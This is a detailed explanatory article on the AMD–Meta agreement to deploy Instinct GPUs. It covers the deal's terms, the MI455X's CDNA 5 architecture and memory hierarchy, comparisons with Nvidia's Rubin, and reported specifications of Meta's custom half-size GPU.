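# The AMD hardware in Meta's first gigawatt: the custom MI450 GPU, Helios racks, and EPYC Venice and Verano CPUs

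## What Meta agreed to deploy, and the terms needed to follow it

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) designs processors for PCs, game consoles and data centers. Meta Platforms, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, runs its services on millions of AMD processors. On February 24, 2026, the two companies announced that Meta would deploy up to 6 gigawatts of Instinct GPUs, AMD's data center chips for AI. A gigawatt is a unit of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. AI companies now often measure a deployment by the power it draws instead of the number of chips in it.

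### The agreement

In the joint press release, AMD (2026) named the parts of the first gigawatt. The GPU is a custom one derived from the MI450 architecture, AMD's 2026 generation, and the CPUs are sixth-generation EPYC server processors, code-named Venice. Both go into Helios, a system that fills a rack and joins 72 GPUs into one machine. The GPUs run ROCm, AMD's software for programming them. The custom GPU has no public product name, and the press release describes it only as optimized for Meta's workloads, though analysts report that it is smaller than the standard chip. AMD scheduled the first shipments for the second half of 2026. *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running* (Dina, 2026) reports that by late October Meta had installed its first Helios systems and was testing them.

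Meta made a binding commitment to buy only the first of the "up to 6 gigawatts" in the agreement, according to AMD's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator. The other five are a plan. On a call with analysts that morning, chief executive Lisa Su spoke of 6 gigawatts over five years and confirmed that the first was committed, according to AMD's (2026) transcript. When an analyst asked whether Meta could opt out of the rest or would have to pay regardless, Su answered that AMD had very good near-term visibility, and described no obligation beyond the first gigawatt. In its report for the quarter that ended on June 27, AMD (2026) still wrote that Meta "intends to deploy up to 6 gigawatts".

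According to the filing, the deal is formally an amendment to a purchase agreement that the companies signed in May 2023, so it extends an existing supply relationship. Meta may buy the GPUs itself, through affiliates or through authorized third parties, which seems to leave room for another company to own some of the racks and run them for Meta.

AMD also gave Meta a warrant, a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each until February 23, 2031. The first portion vests once AMD has shipped the first gigawatt, and the full warrant vests only if Meta buys all six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also pass a series of thresholds that rise to $600 for the last portion. Meta must meet further technical and commercial conditions before it can use any portion that has vested. The full warrant equals just under 10% of the 1,632 million shares AMD had outstanding in June. None of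 it had vested by June 27.

AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, said the hardware is worth "significant double digit billions of dollars per gigawatt" to the company. Meta says it is buying the hardware to diversify its supply. In its announcement, Meta (2026) described a "portfolio-based approach" that combines chips from several suppliers with MTIA, its own accelerator. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in the same announcement that the partnership would "deploy efficient inference compute". This suggests that the chips are for inference (the running of finished models), but neither company has limited them to that use, and AMD has since described the joint work as covering training too.

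### The AMD hardware Meta already had

Meta was slow to show AMD servers in public. ServeTheHome's *AMD and Meta Announce a Massive 6GW Deal* recalls that Meta still presented only Intel machines when AMD's second-generation EPYC had 64 cores and its Intel rival had 28. Su told the analysts that Meta had deployed millions of EPYC processors by February 2026 and ran most of its core services on them. In a July 2026 article on the partnership, AMD (2026) listed the generations by code name: Milan, Bergamo, Turin and now Venice.

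Meta deployed the GPUs later and in smaller numbers. Su said it already had "hundreds of megawatts" of the MI300 and MI350 series, the two Instinct generations before the MI450. Taken at face value, that figure means the committed first gigawatt is larger than all of Meta's earlier Instinct deployments combined.

With the MI300X, Meta and AMD learned to run Instinct GPUs at very large scale and tuned production workloads for ROCm, though AMD's July article does not list those workloads. With the MI350 series, they extended their work to training, including for the ranking and recommendation models behind Meta's feeds and ads. Dina reported from an AMD release that by October 2026, Meta had Instinct GPUs in production for training and for its ranking and recommendation engines.

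Meta had already used AMD's chips for several kinds of work, and it asked for a custom GPU designed for its own workloads. Whether such a chip makes sense depends on what those workloads require of a GPU.

### What a GPU does, and what it is made of

An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called parameters or weights. To use the model, a computer turns the input, such as a sentence, into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. In each layer, it mostly multiplies the current numbers by a grid of weights and adds up the results. A grid of 10,000 by 10,000 holds 100 million weights, so one pass through it takes 100 million multiplications and about as many additions. Few of these operations depend on one another, so a GPU can split them among thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. A general-purpose processor (CPU) has far fewer cores, but they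 are more flexible.

AMD builds its large GPUs from chiplets, small pieces of silicon joined in one package, instead of the single piece once used for most processors. The chiplets that do the arithmetic are called compute dies. Stacks of fast memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory, sit beside them, and the MI450 generation uses the fourth version, HBM4. Smaller pieces are easier to make without defects, and designers can combine them in different proportions, as AMD did for Meta. Su told analysts that the companies "started with the workload" and worked back to a new arrangement of AMD's existing building blocks.

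### Training and inference

Training sets a model's weights. The GPU runs an example through the model, compares the output with the desired one, works backward through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference uses the finished model to produce an answer by running the input forward through the layers, without changing the weights.

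Training a model takes much more memory than running inference on it, because the GPU must keep the corrections and some running averages along with the weights. A common training recipe uses about 16 bytes per parameter, while a model compressed for inference uses one byte or less. But a company trains a model a limited number of times and runs inference whenever someone opens an app, so the cost of each answer adds up quickly for a company with billions of users.

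### Recommendation models and language models

A recommendation model ranks items for a person. When someone opens Instagram, the model uses what is known about that person and about each candidate post to estimate how likely the person is to watch, like or click. To do arithmetic on something like "user 48,213", the model first looks up that user's numbers in an embedding table, which stores a learned list of numbers for each user, ad or item. A table with a billion rows of 128 numbers, at 2 bytes per number, would take up 256 GB, but looking up one user reads only a single 256-byte row. The tables therefore need a lot of memory but little arithmetic. Most of the arithmetic happens in the layers that combine the looked-up numbers into a prediction.

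A large language model (LLM) reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes by predicting the next token, adding it to the text, and predicting again. Reading and writing load a GPU differently. The model can read all the tokens of a question at once, which keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy. It has to write the answer one token at a time, and the GPU must fetch the model's weights from memory again for each new token, so the arithmetic units may be idle much of the time.

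### Memory: how much, and how fast

That waiting is why memory capacity and bandwidth matter separately. Capacity is how many bytes the memory holds, and bandwidth is how many bytes per second the GPU can read from it or write to it.

Suppose a GPU holds a 400 GB model and can read 20,000 GB per second (a round figure for illustration). Reading all the weights once takes 400 / 20,000 = 0.02 seconds. If each token needs all the weights, a single conversation cannot run faster than 50 tokens per second, however much arithmetic the chip can do. Operators partly get around this by serving many users together, since one reading of the weights can then produce a token for each user. Many recent models also use only a fraction of their weights for each token. This reduces the bandwidth they need but not the memory capacity, because the next token may use different weights and so all of them must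 stay in memory.

The number format affects both. A computer can store a weight in 16 bits, in 8 (the format FP8) or in 4 (FP4). Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values, 8 bits 256, and 4 bits only 16. Halving the bits halves the space and the reading time, and chips built for the smaller formats also calculate faster in them. Using fewer bits increases rounding error, which engineers limit by giving each small group of FP4 numbers a shared scaling factor. These factors add a few percent to the size. At least some steps of training usually need more precision than inference.

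### Why size in bytes decides the number of GPUs

Take an LLM with one trillion parameters. In FP8 each parameter takes one byte, so the weights occupy 1,000 GB. The standard top chip of AMD's 2026 generation, the MI455X, has 432 GB of memory. Two of them hold 864 GB, which is too little, so the model needs three. On the MI450X, a relative with 288 GB, it needs four. The same division for the other formats gives:

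| Format | Size of the weights | GPUs needed at 432 GB each | GPUs needed at 288 GB each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit | 2,000 GB | 5 | 7 |
| FP8 | 1,000 GB | 3 | 4 |
| FP4 | 500 GB | 2 | 2 |

The GPU counts in the table are minimums. For each user, an LLM also stores intermediate results from the text so far in memory, so that it does not have to process the whole conversation again for every token. In FP8, three of the larger GPUs have 296 GB left over for these results, and four of the smaller ones have 152 GB. An operator with many users or very long documents would want more GPUs. Spreading the weights across more GPUs also makes reading them faster, because each GPU reads only its own share.

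In FP4 (the last row), the larger chip saves no GPUs for this model, although it leaves more room for users. Whether extra GPU memory is worth its price depends on which models the owner runs.

Training the same trillion-parameter model at 16 bytes per parameter takes 16,000 GB, or at least 38 GPUs of the larger kind. *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026) lists 72 of these GPUs and 31 TB of total memory in a standard Helios rack. The whole training state would therefore fit in one rack, but training within a reasonable time would still take many racks to provide enough computing power.

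### Networks and host processors

When a model is split across several GPUs, they must exchange data constantly. In one common arrangement, each GPU holds a slice of every layer, and the GPUs must combine their partial results before the next layer can start. A model with 100 layers generating 50 tokens per second therefore needs at least 5,000 exchanges per second, and all the GPUs wait during each one. This traffic runs over the scale-up network, the very fast links that let the GPUs in one rack work like a single large processor.

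The scale-out network joins racks into a cluster. It is slower than the scale-up network, so it suits work that the racks can do more independently. In training, for example, each rack can process its own batch of examples and share its weight corrections with the other racks at the end of every step. If a model is too large for the scale-up network, some of its frequent traffic has to travel over the slower links, which is why the number of GPUs in a rack gets so much attention.

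The GPUs also need host CPUs, which load and prepare data and send the GPUs instructions. If a CPU falls behind, expensive GPUs sit idle. AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with a model's help) add to the CPU load. When an agent searches a database or runs code, that step usually runs on a CPU, and the GPU takes over again when the model has to read the result. AMD makes this argument in its July article, and it has an interest in doing so because it sells both kinds of chip. Meta does use EPYC processors this way, to support the computing behind Muse, its personal AI agent.

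## The standard MI455X GPU and its relatives

AMD derives Meta's custom GPU from the same design as the MI455X, its top AI chip of 2026, but has published far more about the MI455X. AMD launched the MI455X on July 23, 2026, with 320 billion transistors, 432 GB of memory and a peak of 40.3 petaflops in FP4. A petaflop is a million billion arithmetic operations per second. The MI355X, which the MI455X replaces, has 185 billion transistors, 288 GB of memory and a peak of about 10 petaflops, according to StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios*.

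### The dies and how they fit together

The package contains twelve pieces of processor silicon and twelve stacks of memory.

| Part | Number | TSMC process | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute die (XCD) | 8 | N2 (2-nanometer) | Does the arithmetic |
| Fabric and cache die (FCD) | 2 | N3P (3-nanometer) | Holds the shared cache and connects the compute dies to memory |
| I/O die | 2 | N3P (3-nanometer) | Connects the GPU to its host CPU, to other GPUs and to the network |
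| HBM4 stack | 12 | (memory) | Stores 36 GB |

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures AMD's processors, gives its manufacturing processes names like "2-nanometer" that no longer measure any part of a transistor. A newer process still fits more transistors into the same area or runs them on less power. In its white paper on CDNA 5, the MI455X's architecture, AMD credits part of the chip's efficiency to the move to N2, TSMC's 2-nanometer process. Arithmetic circuits gain the most from such a move. Cache and input/output circuits shrink much less, so AMD gives up little by making them on an older process.

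AMD stacks four compute dies on top of each fabric and cache die, as Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* describes. It joins them by hybrid bonding, which connects the dies' copper contacts directly, without solder, and so allows many more connections per square millimeter. The memory stacks and I/O dies sit beside these piles, and TSMC's CoWoS-L packaging connects them all through small silicon bridges that carry the wiring between neighbors. CoWoS-L replaces the earlier CoWoS-S and allows larger packages, as Rißka explains in *AMD Instinct MI455X vorgestellt*. StorageReview calls the MI455X the largest chip yet built this way.

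The standard GPU is close to two identical halves, each with one fabric and cache die, four compute dies and six memory stacks. Analysts report that Meta's custom GPU is about half of the standard one. Owners can also divide the standard GPU in software, starting it up as one, two, four or eight partitions. The smallest partition has one compute die and 54 GB of memory.

AMD allowed for defects because N2 was so new. Each compute die has 34 of the basic processing units described below, but AMD switches on only 32, so it can still sell a die with one bad unit in each half. Across the GPU, 16 of the 272 units are spares.

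### How data gets from memory to the arithmetic

The GPU holds a model's weights in twelve stacks of HBM4. Together, the stacks deliver up to 23.3 TB per second, and at that rate the GPU can read its entire memory once in about 19 milliseconds.

The block passes through a fabric and cache die, which keeps a copy in its L2 cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data in case the chip needs it again soon. The two L2 caches hold 192 MB in total and can supply 54 TB per second, more than twice what HBM4 can.

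From there the block moves up into a compute die and reaches a work group processor (WGP), the basic processing unit of the chip. Each WGP has 384 KB of its own local memory and a Tensor Data Mover, a circuit that copies rectangular blocks of data into that memory while the rest of the WGP is still calculating on the previous block. On the MI355X, data had to reach local memory through the registers, the small, very fast stores that feed the arithmetic units directly. The Tensor Data Mover leaves the registers free for numbers already in use.

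The last step is from local memory to the registers and then into the matrix units, which do the multiplying and adding.

| Level | Total on the GPU | Bandwidth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HBM4 | 432 GB | 23.3 TB/s |
| L2 cache | 192 MB | 54 TB/s |
| Local memory in the WGPs | 96 MB | Twice the MI355X's, per unit |
| Registers | 128 MB | Twice the MI355X's, per unit |

Each level in the table is faster than the one above it, but all the levels below HBM4 together hold less than a thousandth as much data as HBM4. A program runs well on this chip if it moves a block of data close to the arithmetic units and uses it many times before fetching the next.

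When the GPU multiplies two large grids of numbers, A and B, several WGPs work on different parts of the answer. They need different pieces of B but the same piece of A. CDNA 5 can fetch that piece from the L2 cache once and send it to all of them, so each WGP doesn't have to fetch its own copy. AMD calls this "up to 4x" bandwidth amplification. The chip makes fewer requests to the L2 cache and HBM4. Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito (2026) point out in *AMD's Instinct MI455X* that neither becomes faster, because the copying happens after the L2 cache.

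### What CDNA 5 changed in the compute unit

The MI355X had 256 active compute units, and the MI455X has 256 active WGPs. All of the fourfold gain in FP4 and FP8 therefore comes from each unit doing more work per clock cycle. Each WGP can do 65,536 FP4 operations per cycle. Multiplying that by 256 WGPs and 2.4 billion cycles per second gives AMD's published figure of 40.26 petaflops.

The MI455X improves most on the MI355X for models that can run in 4 or 8 bits. It runs FP4 and FP8 arithmetic four times as fast, and 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic twice as fast. FP6, a 6-bit format, ran as fast as FP4 on the MI355X but runs at half the FP4 rate on the MI455X.

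AMD also changed how a unit handles threads, the parallel strands of a program. A GPU runs threads in fixed bundles, which AMD calls waves, and every thread in a wave executes the same instruction. The MI355X used waves of 64 threads and fed each wave through a 16-lane arithmetic unit over four cycles. The MI455X uses waves of 32 threads and a 32-lane arithmetic unit, so the whole wave goes through in one cycle. Smaller waves also waste less when some threads in a wave take one branch of a program and the rest take another. The unit has to run both branches while part of the wave sits idle, which now holds up at most 32 threads instead of 64.

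Each thread can also use as many as 1,024 registers, up from 256, so a program can keep more of its working data close to the arithmetic units.

Cozma and colleagues trace the old arrangement to Graphics Core Next, the design behind AMD's compute chips for nearly 15 years. CDNA 5 is closer to AMD's gaming GPUs. One drawback is that the MI455X no longer supports 64-thread waves. AMD says ROCm lets applications use the new hardware without individual tuning, and that may be right for ordinary programs, but code handwritten around 64-thread waves will need changes. Meta probably has some of this code, because it tuned production workloads for earlier Instinct chips.

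Several smaller changes make 4-bit numbers more usable. FP4 numbers can now share a scaling factor in groups of either 16 or 32. An 8-bit factor adds about 6% to the size of a group of 32 and 12.5% to a group of 16, but the smaller group allows a closer fit to the original numbers. In the usual format, scaling factors can only be powers of two, such as 4 or 8. In its explanation of the architecture, AMD describes an additional format with eight steps between consecutive powers of two, which it argues makes training in FP4 practical. The chip also has a new instruction that expands compressed 4-bit values into FP4, FP6 or FP8 just before multiplication.

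### Why AMD dropped the large shared cache

Each compute die in the MI355X had a private 4 MB L2 cache, backed by a shared 256 MB cache that AMD called Infinity Cache. CDNA 5 replaces both layers with the two 96 MB L2 caches, which reduces total capacity from 288 MB to 192 MB.

AMD made the change to increase bandwidth. Each new cache supplies 27 TB/s, which StorageReview reports is 1.5 times what the whole Infinity Cache delivered, so the Infinity Cache must have supplied about 18 TB/s. That was plenty for the MI355X, whose memory delivers 8 TB/s, but it would be slower than the MI455X's memory, which delivers 23.3 TB/s.

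The new layout also makes it easier for compute dies to share results. On AMD's earlier chips, a die had to write out its private cache between steps before other dies could read its results. The new design removes the need for this write-out, according to Chips and Cheese.

A drawback, also described in the correction, is that a WGP can use only the L2 cache in its own half of the chip. When all eight compute dies need the same data, both caches have to hold a copy, so the useful capacity for that data is 96 MB, compared with 256 MB in the old shared cache. A program that repeatedly reads the same 200 MB of data, for example, used to find it in cache and will now have to read HBM4 more often. This might affect the most popular rows of a recommendation model's embedding tables, although each miss causes less delay because HBM4 is much faster than the previous memory.

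The link between the GPU's two halves carries about 14 TB/s, or 7 TB/s in each direction. By default, addresses are spread evenly over all twelve memory stacks, so half of each side's reads go to the other side's memory. With HBM4 running at full speed, those reads use about 5.8 TB/s in each direction, which the link can handle with little to spare. The GPU can instead run as two memory domains, so that each half reads its own six stacks and has its L2 cache to itself, but then the software must put data in the correct half.

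### Why the bandwidth figure changed from 19.6 to 23.3 TB/s

Older descriptions of the chip give a lower memory bandwidth. CRN's *AMD Packs 432 GB Of HBM4 Into Instinct MI400 GPUs*, from June 2025, lists 19.6 TB/s. At the CES trade show in January 2026, AMD still gave 1.4 petabytes per second for a rack of 72 GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware, which is about the same per chip. By the July launch, the per-chip figure had risen to 23.3 TB/s. The memory capacity stayed at 432 GB throughout.

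The difference is in the memory's speed. Each HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections, or pins, so twelve stacks have 24,576. Together they carry 19.66 TB/s at 6.4 billion bits per second per pin, and 23.3 TB/s at about 7.6 billion, the rate that Chips and Cheese gives for the finished chip. AMD evidently kept the same number of pins and ran them about 19% faster. Both figures were correct when AMD gave them, but the later one applies to the chip as launched.

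### How much arithmetic the chip can do per byte

The MI455X can do 40.26 quadrillion FP4 operations per second at peak and read 23.3 trillion bytes per second from its HBM4 memory, a ratio of about 1,730 operations per byte. A program that does fewer operations on each byte it reads has to wait for memory, while one that does more is limited by the speed of the arithmetic units.

Writing text for one user is far below it. An FP4 weight takes up half a byte. Applying it to one token takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the GPU does 4 operations per byte. To reach 1,730, it has to apply each weight to about 432 tokens every time it reads it. (The match with the 432 GB of memory is a coincidence.)

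| Format | Peak rate (petaflops) | Operations per byte at the balance point | Operations per byte for one token | Tokens needed per reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FP4 | 40.26 | 1,728 | 4 | 432 |
| FP8 | 20.13 | 864 | 2 | 432 |
| 16-bit | 5.03 | 216 | 1 | 216 |

Serving 432 users at once would reach the balance point if every token used every weight. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their blocks of weights for each token, need more. If each token goes to one block in 32, the operator needs about 13,800 tokens at a time for every block to get 432. The GPU also has to read each conversation's stored intermediate results separately. So in practice, memory often limits text generation, which AMD describes as memory-bound. Reading a long prompt or training on large batches usually passes the balance point easily.

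The same calculation for the MI355X gives about 1,260 operations per byte in FP4. The MI455X has four times the arithmetic throughput but only 2.9 times the memory bandwidth, so it needs 37% more operations per byte to stay fully busy.

Even if all the data came from the L2 cache at 54 TB/s, the chip would need to do about 750 operations on each byte to reach its peak compute rate. This is why CDNA 5 has so much hardware for sharing one fetched block among several WGPs.

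### How the MI455X compares with Nvidia's Rubin

Nvidia is the largest maker of AI chips, and its competing GPU of 2026 is Rubin. It sells Rubin together with a CPU called Vera, hence the name Vera Rubin for the combined system. StorageReview gives these specifications:

| | AMD MI455X | Nvidia Rubin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors | 320 billion | 336 billion |
| Memory | 432 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 23.3 TB/s | 22 TB/s |
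| FP4 | 40.3 petaflops | 35 petaflops |
| FP8 | 20.1 petaflops | 17.5 petaflops |
| 16-bit | 5.0 petaflops | 4 petaflops |
| Links to other GPUs in the rack | 3.6 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s |
| Network beyond the rack | 2,400 Gb/s | 1,600 Gb/s |
| Link to the host CPU | 256 GB/s | 1.8 TB/s between one CPU and two GPUs |

AMD's clearest advantage over Nvidia's Rubin is memory capacity, which is 50% larger. Its memory bandwidth is 6% higher, but would have been lower than Rubin's at the 19.6 TB/s AMD first planned. Nvidia has a much faster link between CPU and GPU, which helps when a program keeps moving data between the two.

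The FP4 comparison depends on which Nvidia figure is used. AMD says on its product page that it used Nvidia's preliminary specifications for "dense" arithmetic, a rate that excludes operations the chip can skip. That rate is the 35 petaflops in the table. Nvidia's own headline figure is 50 petaflops, as Peddie (2026) notes in *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia’s Rubin directly*. Rubin is 24% ahead if the comparison uses 50 petaflops, and AMD is 15% ahead if it uses 35. The two companies' FP4 formats also scale their numbers differently, and none of these peak rates measures how fast a real model runs.

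### MI400, MI450 and the other names

AMD changed the names of these chips during development, and outside reports have added to the confusion. In June 2025, CRN called the chip with 432 GB of memory the "MI400". At AMD's analyst day that November, the most advanced chip in the series was now called the "MI450", according to HotHardware's *AMD Instinct MI450 Is Coming In 2026 To Challenge NVIDIA's Vera Rubin* (2025). At CES in January 2026, AMD presented the MI430X, MI440X and MI455X. In July, it launched the series with only the MI455X and MI430X (AMD, 2026).

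In rumors, "MI450X" meant the full-size chip, as in TweakTown's *AMD's confirms Instinct MI400 series AI GPUs drop in 2026*. On November 12, 2026, AMD gave the name to a different product with less memory.

| Name | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| MI400 | The whole 2026 family. In 2025, also the planned top chip |
| MI450 | AMD's late-2025 name for the top chip, and the design from which it derives Meta's custom GPU |
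| MI455X | The standard top chip, with 432 GB, for Helios racks |
| MI450X | Since November 2026, a version with 288 GB, also for Helios. In earlier rumors, the full-size chip |
| MI440X | A model AMD named in January 2026 and left out of its July launch statement |
| MI430X | A chip for scientific computing, with 432 GB, due in 2027 |

The MI430X is for work that needs 64-bit numbers, such as simulating the climate or the inside of a reactor. It reaches 288 teraflops (thousandths of a petaflop) in that format, compared with 5 for the MI455X. In exchange, its FP4 rate drops to 9.2 petaflops, less than a quarter of the MI455X's, as Peddie (2026) reports in *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios*. Both chips have the same memory capacity and bandwidth, and AMD lists 256 WGPs for each. AMD seems to have changed the arithmetic hardware inside the WGPs and kept much of what surrounds them. The MI430X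 is a useful precedent for Meta's GPU because it shows that AMD is willing to make quite different chips from one generation's design.

The MI450X has the same computing power, memory bandwidth and network links as the MI455X but a third less memory, according to ServerNews' *AMD представила ускорители Instinct MI450X с уменьшенным объёмом памяти* (2026), a Russian summary of AMD's announcement. Despite the similar name, it does not match analysts' reports of Meta's smaller GPU, because it has the standard chip's full computing power. AMD has not published a price.

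It is unclear how AMD arrived at 288 GB. Peddie writes that the MI450X has eight stacks of HBM4, and eight of the MI455X's 36 GB stacks would make 288 GB. But eight stacks have 16,384 data pins, and each pin would have to carry about 11.4 billion bits per second to reach 23.3 TB/s, 50% more than on the MI455X. This may be possible, since Rubin gets 22 TB/s from eight stacks, at about 10.7 billion bits per second per pin. But it would be odd for AMD to put much faster memory in its lower-cost chip.

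Twelve stacks of 24 GB also make 288 GB. They would match the MI455X's bandwidth at the same memory speed, and AMD could build them from the same memory chips, stacked eight high instead of twelve. ServerNews gives no stack count. Judging by the bandwidth, twelve shorter stacks are more likely, but AMD has not confirmed this.

### The DeepSeek-R1 result

Along with the MI450X, AMD published a speed measurement for the MI455X. In October 2026 its own laboratory ran DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese LLM with 671 billion parameters, on a Helios system and measured 21,333 tokens per second per GPU. In FP4, the model's weights take up about 336 GB before scaling factors, so they fit on a single MI455X but not on a single MI450X.

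The test followed the rules of MLPerf Inference, the benchmark suite run by the industry group MLCommons. AMD compared its result with Nvidia's published result for a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs (version 6.1, entry 6.1-0106). Nvidia's entry is in the Closed Division, which requires everyone to run the same model so that the hardware can be compared. AMD claims up to 30% more throughput, which puts Nvidia at roughly 16,400 tokens per second per GPU.

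Nvidia submitted its result to MLPerf, but AMD did not submit the one it announced in November. Peddie therefore advises buyers to check the number formats, system configurations and software versions behind both results before relying on the 30% figure. AMD's result is plausible given the two chips' specifications, but AMD was measuring its own product.

AMD used the benchmark's Offline scenario, in which the system has all the questions from the start and can batch them freely. StorageReview describes two other scenarios, Server and Interactive, that limit how long users wait, which can greatly reduce speed. Wccftech's *MLPerf v5.1 AI Inference Benchmark Showdown* lists Nvidia's previous generation, Blackwell Ultra, at 5,842 tokens per second per GPU on DeepSeek-R1 in the Offline scenario and 2,907 in the Server scenario. AMD's 21,333 is a fair guide to bulk work such as labeling millions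 of posts overnight, but a poor guide to a chatbot and an even poorer one to Meta's recommendation models, which load a GPU differently.

AMD attributes its lead partly to having 20% more memory bandwidth than the Nvidia system, but the gap in the published specifications is 6%. A 20% gap would require each Rubin to run at about 19.4 TB/s instead of the 22 TB/s in Nvidia's preliminary figures, so AMD was apparently comparing against a slower configuration.

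The result also allows a rough estimate of how much of the chip's peak a real model uses. DeepSeek-R1 applies about 37 billion of its parameters to each token, and each parameter takes two operations, for a total of 74 billion operations per token. At 21,333 tokens per second, this comes to 1.6 petaflops, around 4% of the FP4 peak. The estimate leaves out prompt processing and attention over earlier text. Even if these doubled the total, the MI455X would use less than a tenth of its peak arithmetic on a test designed to show its highest throughput.

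## Meta's custom GPU: what AMD has said and what is reported

AMD has not published the die count, memory size or speed of the GPU in Meta's first gigawatt. Almost everything it has said about the design comes from its February 24, 2026 conference call. The figures in circulation come from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, and became widely known five months after the call.

### What AMD said in February

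Barclays analyst Tom O'Malley asked on the call what "custom" meant and whether the system would change too. According to AMD's transcript, Lisa Su answered that the design started with the workloads Meta expects to run in the highest volume, and that AMD could take its existing chiplets and "configure them in different ways". The changes extend to the GPU's board and the surrounding system.

Su added that AMD was "not doing full ASIC", which she said usually takes a lot more time. An ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit, is a chip designed from the start for one kind of work. Jean Hu, the finance chief, said the custom chip needed "no additional tape out". She had earlier called it "just another variant of MI450" and said the extra operating expense was "quite minimal".

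Su named no workload and gave no figures. She said AMD had never before made a custom GPU of this style, and that she expected more of them for customers with high-volume workloads. When Harsh Kumar of Piper Sandler asked whether Meta had come to AMD with an idea for a chip, she described a joint effort to "enhance the base standard product". Analysts later described a chip half the size of the standard product, which her phrase gave little reason to expect.

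### Why the custom GPU needs no new tape-out

At tape-out, designers send a finished chip layout to the factory. The factory uses it to make a set of masks, which work like stencils for printing each layer of circuitry onto silicon. For the most advanced processes, a full set costs tens of millions of dollars, and the first chips come back months later. If the engineers then find a serious fault, they have to correct the layout and pay for new masks.

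Because AMD builds its GPU from chiplets, it can make a half-size version for a customer by putting fewer compute dies in the package. The masks fix what is inside each compute die, but AMD chooses the number of dies when it assembles the package, so a package with four needs the same masks as one with eight. If the GPU were a single piece of silicon, AMD would have to switch off half of each full-size chip, which wastes silicon, or design and tape out a smaller chip.

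A smaller package still needs its own base, with its own wiring between the dies, and AMD has to test how the package handles power and heat. The wiring also requires masks, though they are much coarser and cheaper than those for a 2-nanometer processor. Hu was presumably talking about the processor dies.

AMD is varying the mix of dies and the height of the memory stacks for a single buyer, Meta, but it had already varied both in its MI300 generation. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI300* describes that generation's package as four quadrants of silicon surrounded by eight memory stacks. AMD sold it in two main versions. The MI300X had eight GPU compute dies and 192 GB of memory, while the MI300A, for supercomputers, had six GPU compute dies, three CPU dies and 128 GB of memory in shorter stacks.

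With a full custom chip, Meta's engineers could choose the arithmetic units, change how data moves and leave out anything their models don't use, as they do with Meta's in-house MTIA accelerators. They would also have to supply a compiler and libraries. With the AMD GPU, Meta can change only what AMD can vary without redesigning a die, mainly the number of compute dies, the number and height of the memory stacks, the clock speed, the package and the board.

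Hu's remark about the tape-out therefore means that Meta's GPU can't have, for example, new circuits for an unusual number format or more local memory in each processing unit. It also can't be a counterpart of the MI430X, whose different arithmetic hardware presumably required its own compute die.

### The reported specification

On July 22, 2026, the day before AMD launched the MI455X, SemiAnalysis reported that Meta's GPU is a cut-down chip with half the compute silicon and half as many memory stacks as the full-size one (Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin, 2026, *Meta's Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset*). The stacks are also shorter, with eight memory chips each (8-Hi) instead of twelve (12-Hi).

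Two other articles give figures for this, both citing SemiAnalysis. Tom's Hardware's *Meta to use custom AMD Instinct MI400 accelerators with 144GB of HBM4* gives 144 GB of memory in six stacks. 金融界's *算力减半显存缩至1/3，Meta定制AMD MI450X遭SemiAnalysis直指团队文化问题* (2026), which the Chinese financial site labels as AI-generated, gives four compute dies and six stacks of 24 GB. The memory figures agree, but neither article independently confirms them.

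A standard 36 GB stack contains twelve memory chips, so each chip holds 3 GB, and eight of them make a 24 GB stack. The totals are then:

- MI455X: 12 stacks × 36 GB = 432 GB
- Meta's custom GPU: 6 stacks × 24 GB = 144 GB

Halving the number of stacks cuts the capacity to 216 GB, and shortening them removes a third of that, leaving 144 GB. The custom GPU would therefore have half the compute silicon of the MI455X but only a third of its memory.

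The reported chip also matches half of an MI455X. AMD could build it around one fabric-and-cache die, with the four compute dies and six memory stacks that normally attach to it. Or it could keep both fabric-and-cache dies and attach half the usual number of compute dies and memory stacks to each. The first design seems more likely, because the second would preserve the full 192 MB of cache but require AMD to pay for another large die and leave half the memory connections unused.

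The least certain part is input and output (I/O), meaning the links to other GPUs, the host CPU and the network. Ma and colleagues assume that it stays the same, because Meta's version of the Helios rack has as many switches as the standard one. Each GPU would then keep the standard 3.6 TB/s of bandwidth to the others in its rack, twice as much as the standard chip has relative to its computing power. It would probably also need both of the standard chip's I/O dies, and AMD has not said whether one fabric and cache die can connect to both. If AMD used only one I/O die, the bandwidth might fall to 1.8 TB/s.

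SemiAnalysis is the only source for the exact numbers, and it does not say where it got them. It says only that it had reported the custom design for months in its Accelerator Model, a product for paying clients. The reported design fits what AMD said in February, since a half-size package needs no new compute die. SemiAnalysis also says that Meta intends the chip for recommendation, and ranking posts and ads could plausibly be Meta's "highest volume" work. But a GPU with six compute dies would fit AMD's statements just as well.

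### Working out the bandwidth and peak speed

None of these articles gives the memory bandwidth or peak arithmetic rate of Meta's GPU. Both can be estimated from the standard chip if the reported die and stack counts are right.

An HBM4 stack has the same number of data pins whatever its height, so six stacks at the MI455X's memory speed deliver roughly 11.7 TB/s, half the standard 23.3 TB/s. Tom's Hardware still used the older figure of 19.6 TB/s in July. Half of that is 9.8 TB/s, which would be correct only if AMD ran the memory at the slower speed it first planned for the MI455X.

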